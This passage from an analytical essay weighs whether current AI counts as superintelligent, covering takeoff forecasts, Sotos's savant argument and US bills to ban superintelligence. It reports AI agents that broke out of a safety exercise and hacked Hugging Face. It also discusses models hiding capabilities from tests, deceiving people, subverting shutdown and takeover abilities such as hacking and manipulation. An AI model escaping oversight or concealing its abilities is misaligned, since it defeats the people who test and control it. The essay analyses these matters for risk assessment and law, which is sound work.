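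Counting coffee mugs isn't a specialist skill, so these failures don't directly affect whether a system meets a specialist-based definition. They matter indirectly because many specialists, including radiologists, surgeons and pathologists, rely on vision, and a model that proves theorems could still read X-rays poorly.

The evidence also comes from different systems. Anthropic's internal research model found the 3SUM algorithm, whereas Humanity's First Exam came from a team at Google and presumably tested only the models Anthropic had released. The internal model may well have the same weakness in vision, but a judge can't assume so. A judge also can't treat the best results of several companies' models as the record of one system.

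### The enzyme dispute

The 3SUM paper is unusual in describing exactly what the model was asked to do and how much people intervened. It is hard to judge how independently a model worked without that information, as a dispute over a biological discovery shows.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did.

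*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

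Both sides could be honest, since two groups searching the same public databases for systems like CRISPR might well find the same one, with or without AI. The agents might also have found it only because a biologist at Anthropic told them where to look or recognized which of many candidates was interesting. The enzyme system would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from the result how independent the agents were.

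A judge would need the complete instructions, a record of every human intervention, and the candidates that people rejected. Repeating the search with fresh agents and no biologist would also help. If the agents had no access to news of the first discovery but still found the same system and ranked it highly, that would be good evidence of independence.

The names on a paper also don't show how much the AI contributed. Quanta reports that OpenAI has published recent mathematical results under the company's name, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, says that credit belongs to people. These policies would assign credit the same way whether a person had supplied the main idea or only pressed a button.

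### The verdict on frontier models

Frontier models meet the one-field definition in theoretical computer science, and they probably meet it in number theory too. TasteVal provides some evidence that they also meet it in AI research, though it compared them with the best attempt from a small pool of experts.

The full definition is more demanding, and the 3SUM session is the best single piece of evidence that a model meets it. The model developed a method that leading specialists had looked for and missed. It adapted by first solving an easier version of the problem and then extending the solution. It pursued a goal that nobody had set, which required some planning, and it received no help. Other tests provide further evidence. The best models can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do and can complete some software tasks that take a person a week.

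The main weakness in this case is selection. Companies announce the sessions that succeed, and one success doesn't show how many similar sessions produced nothing. Specialists have unsuccessful projects too, so a fair comparison would give both sides the same set of open problems and count how many each solved. Whether Claude's change of direction counts in its favor is also debatable. A researcher who drops an assignment to make a major discovery shows independence, but an employer who needed the original work might prefer someone more obedient.

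The evidence supports a cautious yes in theoretical computer science under the conditions set out above. Someone who required improvement that carries over from one job to the next would have to say no, because nobody has shown that a released model steadily improves this way.

Current AI models are not superintelligent under a breadth-based definition. In medicine, they have beaten generalists more convincingly than they have beaten specialists. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and many fields have no good comparison between models and specialists.

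Williams gives two interpretations of the Riemann proof. It may be a sign that AI is close to the kind of superintelligence Bostrom described, or the ability behind it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. In the second case, models would solve the hardest problems in those subjects but struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.

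So far, Yudkowsky's suggestion fits the results better than a simple division between abstract and practical work. Models have had their clearest successes in fields where software can check an answer. They did badly at judging philosophical arguments, which are as abstract as mathematics but can't be checked this way. If he is right, models will next outperform specialists in fields where someone can build a reliable test, whatever the subject.

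Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has already reached the human level in a broad sense. Their claim concerns AGI rather than superintelligence, so someone could accept it and still conclude that no system is superintelligent under a breadth-based definition. The single-try scores on Humanity's First Exam fit their view quite well, but the consistency scores fit it less well, particularly if matching a person includes being as dependable as one.

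## When superiority in one field has wide effects

Current AI models don't meet a definition of superintelligence that requires breadth, but an AI may not need breadth to change the long-term future. Nuclear physicists changed relations between countries within a few years, though few of them were experts in diplomacy or war. An AI that outperformed specialists in a single well-chosen field might have effects just as large.

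### Savants and catastrophe

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that narrow systems are the more urgent danger. Like Schneider, he calls them "savants", meaning software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few fields. His argument goes as follows:

1. An intelligence that can't communicate or move anything can't hurt anyone, however clever it is. It needs what Sotos calls "peripheral systems", such as weapons, laboratories or even words.
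2. The peripheral systems largely determine how much harm an intelligence can do. Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in two years. He couldn't have done it in Switzerland.
3. Some peripheral systems that could end civilization already exist, and humans control them.
4. A malicious person with savant software can therefore pose much the same threats as a hostile superintelligence, and can do so sooner.

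Sotos's main example is biotechnology. Software that was superhuman at biological design and useless at everything else could help someone cause a pandemic. The software wouldn't have to learn after its release, make plans or act independently, because the person would do all that. Software this dangerous would still not meet the full specialist-based definition.

Sotos also tries to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add. If N people or machines can each end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, then civilization's median survival time is

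ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a P of one in a million, the median time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P would shorten it by only 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

These losses are tiny because the calculation assumes the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, equivalent to about 50,000 of his biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than a murderous superintelligence, and likely to come sooner. Even then, adding the superintelligence would halve the median, from about 14 years to seven. His argument is a good reason to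 worry about savants first, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is unimportant.

He also claims that savant software for biotechnology must arrive before superintelligence, since a superintelligence has to excel at biotechnology too. That doesn't follow, because a general model could become superhuman at biology and many other subjects at around the same time. But his advice to make laboratories and weapons harder to misuse doesn't depend on the order. Doing so protects against malicious people now, and it would also slow down a superintelligence that needed physical materials it didn't yet have.

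### Strategically important fields

A pocket calculator is a savant by Sotos's definition, so the danger clearly depends on the field. Yampolskiy claims that an AI needs to be superior to humans only in "a few strategic domains" to be dangerous, but he doesn't list them. Bostrom's 2014 book does offer a list, of six abilities he calls "superpowers":

| Ability | What superiority could bring |
|---|---|
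| Intelligence amplification | Improvements to the AI itself |
| Strategizing | Success at distant goals, even against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers and influence over governments |
| Hacking | Control of other people's computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | New weapons, surveillance tools and other inventions |
| Economic productivity | Money to buy influence and resources |

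An AI working with a malicious person might need only one of these abilities, because the person can supply the rest. An AI acting alone would probably need several. A system with brilliant hacking skills but no ability to strategize could break into a bank, yet it couldn't plan how to use the money or avoid being switched off.

Some of the abilities fit a specialist-based definition better than others. Hacking has professionals, and a tester can check whether a break-in worked. The specialists in social manipulation are much harder to name, and might be diplomats, advertisers or con artists.

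Hacking may also be among the first of these abilities to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that AI hacking would scare people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because AI was improving quickly at coding. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The flaws could let someone with limited access to a computer gain much more control over it. The AI also drafted fixes, so superiority in this field can help defenders as well as attackers.

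A narrow AI skill can have wide effects if it is cheap to use, even if AI never gains another one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years and $15,000 in eight. If a result on the scale of the recent mathematical proofs cost $15,000, many people could afford one.

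### The AI 2027 ladder

Intelligence amplification is a special case because an AI with this ability could use it to acquire the others, as in Good's intelligence explosion. An AI that outperformed specialists in AI research might therefore go on to outperform specialists in other fields.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, work this out in detail. They wrote it to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecast has four milestones:

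| Milestone | Compared with people | Speedup | Human-only time to next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best coder on AI research tasks | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
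| Artificial superintelligence | Vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | None | April 2028 |

The first three systems must also be about 30 times as fast as the best people and cheap enough to run in large numbers. "Speedup" means how much faster AI software improves with the system's help than with human researchers alone. "Human-only time" is how long people alone would take to reach the next milestone. Both measures apply when computing power stays roughly fixed.

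Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation to combine the two columns, but a simple formula gives nearly the same answers for the last two steps. If the human-only time is T and the speedup rises exponentially from a to b along the way, then

calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, T is 19 years, a is 25 and b is 250, which gives 0.3 years. The final step would take humans alone 95 years, but the forecast puts it at about two months. The forecast is so fast because of these speedups. If the speedup stayed at 25, the final step would take almost four years.

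Each step depends on a different assumption.

Besides coding skill, a researcher needs "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that developers can teach this in much the same way as coding, or find a new method within a few years of human-only work. They admit that research decisions are much harder to score than code.

**From superhuman to superintelligent researcher.** This step assumes that AI can improve far beyond the best human. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's must be worth 16 times the best researcher's. The step also assumes that research doesn't run into steeply diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI's research work 16 times as valuable. Tom Davidson, who has built a similar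 model, gives an estimate equivalent to only 2.3 times. Progress would still accelerate at 2.3, but not at anything below two.

**From superintelligent researcher to superintelligence.** The last step extends the AI's superiority from AI research to every other field. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that much of its research skill will transfer, so that this step takes only about half as much progress as the previous one. But their 80% interval for how long humans would need without AI's help runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the April 2028 date deserves little confidence.

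The speedups are also rough guesses. One important input is a survey of eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One way of estimating the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher gave a factor of 417, but Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected that as too high and chose 25.

### Experiments, computing power and data

One objection is that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this. They estimate that superhuman coders would speed up coding about 100-fold but research only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for results and decide what to do next.

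They reply that an AI can also choose better experiments. If researchers learned three times as much from each experiment, progress could triple even if experiments took as long as before. This is a good answer to the claim that waiting time is a fixed limit, but it depends on how much better than people an AI can become at choosing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal suggest that some improvement is possible, at least when someone else has set the problem and the measure of success.

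Computing power is a tighter limit, since a larger or faster workforce has to share the same machines. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers with a thirtieth of the computing power would work at 22% of their normal speed. Making everyone 30 times faster would therefore make progress only about seven times faster. They extrapolated the 22% from informal polls, one of which had six respondents, so the true limit could be much tighter or looser.

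Genewein and colleagues describe AI progress as depending on how fast resources grow relative to the rising difficulty of research. They estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold per year. They note higher estimates, including one by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, links that paper to the idea that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. With enough extra research effort, progress could speed up even as discoveries became harder.

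What this growth produces depends on how ability responds to it. If each equal improvement takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, ability rises by the same amount every year. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it rises tenfold every year. Feedback from AI research could make growth faster still. Suppose ability x grows at a rate kx², so that a more able AI improves itself disproportionately faster. Then

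x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

which becomes infinite at time 1/(kx₀). No real system can do that, so the growth must slow down at some point. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when this would happen for AI research.

They think developers may get around a shortage of training data by having AI systems generate their own data through practice, in simulations and in the real world. This should work well in fields such as coding, where a program can be tested in seconds. It would be much slower in medicine, where a treatment's long-term effects may take years to appear.

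### Does skill at AI research transfer?

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that *AI 2027* says too little about which activities make up AI research, and therefore which abilities an AI would need to speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss an objection from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue that AI research needs such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it needs a broad set of abilities, but they expect companies to automate it early because they have strong incentives and plenty of data.

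The range of skills that AI research requires affects the first and last steps of the ladder in opposite ways. If the work needs broad judgement, a superhuman AI researcher will be hard to build but will already have many of the abilities that other fields require. If coding and a narrow kind of experimental skill are enough, such a system will be easier to build but may not be much use in medicine or law. Anyone who forecasts that both steps will be easy needs a separate argument for each.

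Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research. But they doubt that this will quickly lead to superiority in other fields, partly because AI developers need data from those fields. Evidence that AI research is accelerating therefore doesn't address their doubt.

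### The forecasts of November 2026

The best recent evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It draws on internal Anthropic data that few outsiders have seen, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year.

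The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is of little help in judging whether the gains extend to messier work.

Several forecasters have revised their predictions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather use only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks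 AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (*'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026) reported in Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

Tadepalli doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. He thinks Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR didn't rule out as an important cause. He is also skeptical of staff polls in which reported speedups from AI reached 12 times. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare frontier AI with an older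 model, GPT-5.2, so that figure excludes any help the older model already gave.

The forecasters' record gives reasons for caution in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move by years within a few months are fragile. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

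It seems reasonable to take seriously the possibility of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but to be much less confident that broad superintelligence would follow within months. METR's findings are direct evidence about the first prediction but only weak evidence about the second.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

A series of milestones based on human specialists is more useful for forecasting than a single date for "superintelligence". Williams separates three claims that people often make together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. The first claim requires a definition based on one field, and the second requires one based on breadth across fields. The third is about effects, so forecasters have to measure things like economic growth and new technology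 rather than test scores.

For risk assessment, a breadth-based definition would give a warning too late, because a system could cause a catastrophe long before it outperformed people at nearly everything. It makes more sense to set a separate threshold for each dangerous field. Anthropic already has an early warning threshold for automated AI research, and an early warning should come while the risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed this threshold, and METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

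A risk assessor should also adjust the abilities that the definition requires to suit the threat. The definition should require planning and independence when the threat is an AI acting outside human control, but not when the threat is people misusing AI. In cases of misuse, the definition may not need to require that the AI outperform specialists, because an AI that only matched them could be dangerous if thousands of people without their skills could use it.

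The breadth-based definition is better for describing general intelligence. A system that designs proteins better than any biologist may change medicine, but its success doesn't show whether it could run a school, settle a lawsuit or understand a joke.

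## Writing the definition into law

A definition in a statute has to do more than guide a forecast, because someone may go to prison for building a system that meets it. Two bills in the US Congress define artificial superintelligence quite differently, and neither has become law. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the UK are also seeking a ban.

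Legislators can't rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", because the US government has started using the word loosely. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology now has a page called *Super intelligence* about its work developing guidelines and tests for AI. If the word covers AI in general, a law that uses it without defining it could apply even to spam filters.

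### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025 as S. 2938. Under this bill, an AI is superintelligent only if it has all three of the following traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- **Long autonomous operation.** It can work effectively by itself "for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
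- **Breadth.** It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior.
- **Self-modification.** It can potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control and pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Long operation and learning also appear in the specialist-based definition, though the bill includes learning only as one of the areas in which the AI must perform well. The bill's self-modification condition is new. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines, but his definition didn't require it. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make the bill's condition easier to meet, because an official would have to show only that a system might be able to change itself and that the change might defeat human oversight.

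The definition has little direct effect because the bill's duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not it is superintelligent. These developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the settings a model learns in training). No one could release such a system without following these rules, and anyone who broke them would pay a fine of at least $1 million per day.

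The definition of superintelligence only guides what the testing program studies. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent, and would propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalization. Vague wording would do limited harm because nobody would face a penalty just for building a superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill's referral to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

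### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill's definition of superintelligence determines what is illegal. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

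Sanders and Casar had announced the bill on September 3, and their descriptions of superintelligence varied:

| Document | Comparison with humans | Alternative way to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
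| Press release, September 3 | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments |
| Bill, September 23, as reported | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The first row comes from the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the second from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The two documents accompanied the same announcement, but they differ on whether an AI that equals humans is superintelligent.

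Stan describes the introduced bill as covering a system that beats human performance. The Associated Press report by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call also use "exceeds". These reports are weaker evidence than the statutory wording because a journalist could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceed". The difference between the two phrases would greatly change the scope of the ban.

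The bill also bans any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". In a November 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen explains that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. He and Roll Call identify several of them:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
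- the ability to "uplift", or give meaningful help with, the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability to modify its own functions

The press release also promised to ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, before Sanders and Casar wrote their bill, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

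The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition but clearer about the human standard, because it specifies "all humans". It does not require the AI to be independent or to modify itself.

That wording works well for a petition, since people who disagree about where superintelligence begins can still agree that such a system would qualify. It would work less well as a prohibition, because a developer could legally build a system that surpassed everyone at 80% of cognitive tasks. If a regulator waited for tests to prove that the system also surpassed everyone at the remaining tasks, it might already be very hard to control.

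### Applying the definitions to four systems

Four imaginary systems show how much the definitions differ:

- **A protein-folding system** predicts protein shapes better than any scientist and does nothing else.
- **A human-level generalist** equals a competent professional in most fields, including AI research, and can work alone for weeks. It surpasses nobody.
- **A hacking specialist** breaks into computers better than any person and needs no help once someone gives it a target. It is poor at other work.
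- **A superhuman adviser** far surpasses every expert in nearly every field but only answers questions.

| System | Hawley-Blumenthal definition | Sanders-Casar summary | Sanders-Casar bill, as reported | Precursor ban | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding system | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Human-level generalist | If it could modify itself | Yes | No | Yes | No |
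| Hacking specialist | No | Possibly | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Superhuman adviser | If easily made autonomous and self-modifying | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The protein-folding system is the easiest case. It might fall under the precursor ban if predicting a toxin's shape counted as helping to design a biological weapon. That would be an odd result for a tool that thousands of biologists use, so a regulator would need to decide how much help the ban allows.

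The human-level generalist has two of the three Hawley-Blumenthal traits, since it works alone and matches people in most fields. Whether it meets the definition depends on the third, self-modification. It is competent at AI research, so it could probably improve its own code if its developer gave it access, and the developer might be able to do that easily. The bill doesn't define "easily", which could mean an afternoon's work for one engineer or six months of retraining.

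The hacking specialist falls outside the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, however dangerous, because it lacks breadth. The Sanders-Casar alternative is meant for threats of this kind, since it covers systems able to disempower humanity. But it probably doesn't cover this system either, because an AI skilled only at hacking couldn't plan a takeover, and if a malicious person planned it, the AI wouldn't have both planned and carried it out itself. The September 3 summary is broader because it includes "undermining the U.S. government", which a series of break-ins at federal agencies might do.

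The superhuman adviser best shows how the Hawley-Blumenthal definition differs from the others. The adviser can't act alone, but an engineer could probably turn it into an agent, which would satisfy the condition on autonomy. To meet the whole definition, it would also need some potential to modify itself. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban the adviser as it is, because exceeding humans in most fields is enough to meet that bill's definition.

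### How single words change the result

Much of this disagreement comes from two small choices in the wording. If the Hawley-Blumenthal definition required only one of its three traits instead of all three, the generalist and the adviser would both qualify. The hacking specialist might also qualify, if breaking into any network it encounters counts as working toward a broad objective.

Replacing "or" with "and" in the Sanders-Casar definition would instead narrow it. A system would have to exceed humans in most fields and also be able to carry out humanity's disempowerment. None of the four systems would meet both requirements. The adviser would no longer qualify because it can only recommend actions.

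The choice between "match" and "exceed" determines whether the generalist counts as superintelligent and how close current systems are to the threshold. Chen and colleagues, who think AI has already reached the human level, would presumably have to conclude that the September 3 summary describes a ban on existing models. Under "exceed", they could accept the same evidence without concluding that existing models would be banned.

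However, "exceed" gives little protection unless the law also specifies which humans AI must exceed. Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal definition nor the Sanders-Casar summary does. Frontier models probably exceed untrained adults in most academic and professional fields already, since few adults know much about tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, but no current system exceeds specialists in nearly enough fields to qualify. A drafter could remove most of this uncertainty by writing "trained specialists in that field" instead of "humans".

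The number of fields in which an AI must outperform specialists is just as unclear. If an official list had 200 fields, "most" would mean at least 101, "essentially all" might mean 190 or more, and "a broad range" could mean 40. A developer would also want to know who draws up the list and how finely it divides the fields.

Testing errors affect the two structures differently. Suppose a regulator has a separate test for each of the three Hawley-Blumenthal traits, each test detects its trait 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The regulator would miss about 27% of the superintelligent systems it tested, because a system must test positive for all three traits. If the regulator instead tested for each of the six precursors, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, a ban on any one precursor would wrongly catch about 26% of harmless systems. A legislator who worries most about missing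 a dangerous system has a reason to prefer a law that any one precursor can trigger, but should expect more mistaken bans.

### Whether the 2026 bill bans existing AI

Schlangen argues that the precursor ban covers AI already in use. His best evidence is a September press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. The bill would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use only within a company.

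In the wording on AI research, "automate" might mean taking over the whole process, which current models haven't done, or parts of it, which they do every day. "Greatly accelerate" is vague too. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic counts as great acceleration, but thinks "automate" covers current models anyway.

His conclusion seems right for frontier models, but a literal reading would also cover a poker program that bluffs, because it can deceive humans. Nobody thinks such a program is on the way to superintelligence. The requirement that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence might exclude it, but a court would have to decide that without much guidance.

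Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A company that trained a larger version of a model already known to speed up AI research could hardly deny that it knew the risk. But a small company that adapted somebody else's model might have no idea whether the ban covered it. US courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so vague wording could invalidate the ban as well as make it unfair.

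Because the precursor ban is so broad, the definition of superintelligence matters much less. A system that exceeded humans in most fields would almost certainly be able to deceive people or accelerate AI research, so the precursor ban would already cover it. The choice between "match" and "exceed", or between "most" and "a broad range", would rarely decide a case.

Casar answers that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. Roll Call reports that he told reporters he was excited about AI's potential to produce medical breakthroughs. The pause applies only above a computing threshold, so this is a fair response to anyone who thinks it would cover every chatbot and X-ray reader. But Casar's answer doesn't address Schlangen's objection, which is about the precursor ban.

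The sponsors could make a stronger reply, that the bill should cover some existing AI. They note in their press release that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one case, over a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Someone who considers these systems too dangerous to keep running would see covering them as the purpose of the law.

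On that view, the problem is what happens to existing models once the law takes effect. Under the Sanders and Casar summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to conduct unauthorized cyberattacks. This implies that a company could repair a model instead of destroying it. But removing an ability from a trained model is difficult, particularly one that draws on ordinary programming skill. A model uses the same knowledge to find a security flaw whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

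Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something narrower, calling for "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, though Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill. Schlangen notes that the broader bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would still need its own definition.

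### Setting limits on measurable abilities

One way to improve the precursor ban is to attach a number to each ability. Instead of outlawing the "capacity" to hack, for example, a law could direct a regulator to set a limit as follows:

1. The regulator builds a private set of practice networks and records how often professional hackers break into each one.
2. Testers give the AI the same networks, with the tools a criminal could realistically add.
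3. The law restricts the AI if it succeeds more often than the professionals, or succeeds at all on the best-defended networks.
4. The regulator replaces the networks regularly, so that developers can't train their models on them.

A limit like this would apply to the specialist hacking system but not to the protein-folding system. It also avoids the disputes over breadth, because nobody has to decide whether hacking, law and medicine together make up "most domains". Each limit is in effect a specialist-based definition for one dangerous field. Where the threat is misuse by amateurs, the limit should sometimes be below specialist level.

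Some precursors are much harder to measure than hacking. For AI research, a law might limit how much a model speeds up progress. But METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from below to above a twofold speedup, depending on the analysis. If that were the legal limit, the company and the regulator could each choose a defensible method and reach opposite conclusions.

A model might also hide what it can do, so tests give better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of "scheming behavior" includes an AI hiding its true capabilities from the people who design or run it. A regulator could require the developer to retrain a copy of the model specifically to pass the test. This makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but it adds expense and can't rule out hiding.

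Limits on particular abilities miss dangers that nobody has listed. A system might stay just below every limit and still be dangerous because it combines moderate skill in hacking, persuasion and strategy. Developers can also usually measure an ability only after at least some training, so a ban on developing the system might take effect when the system already exists and somebody could steal it.

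### Setting limits on computing power

Computing power has the great advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a typical language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of adjustable settings and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion settings that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. With 20% more settings, it would be over.

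Training on this scale is also hard to hide. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need almost 800 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. To finish in a month, a developer needs roughly 10,000 chips, a building to house them, and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can look for these without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

But the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. A large model that generates videos might cross the threshold, while a smaller model trained to specialize in hacking might not. The threshold also counts only the operations used in training, so it misses any abilities a company could add later by connecting the model to better tools or letting it work for weeks on each problem.

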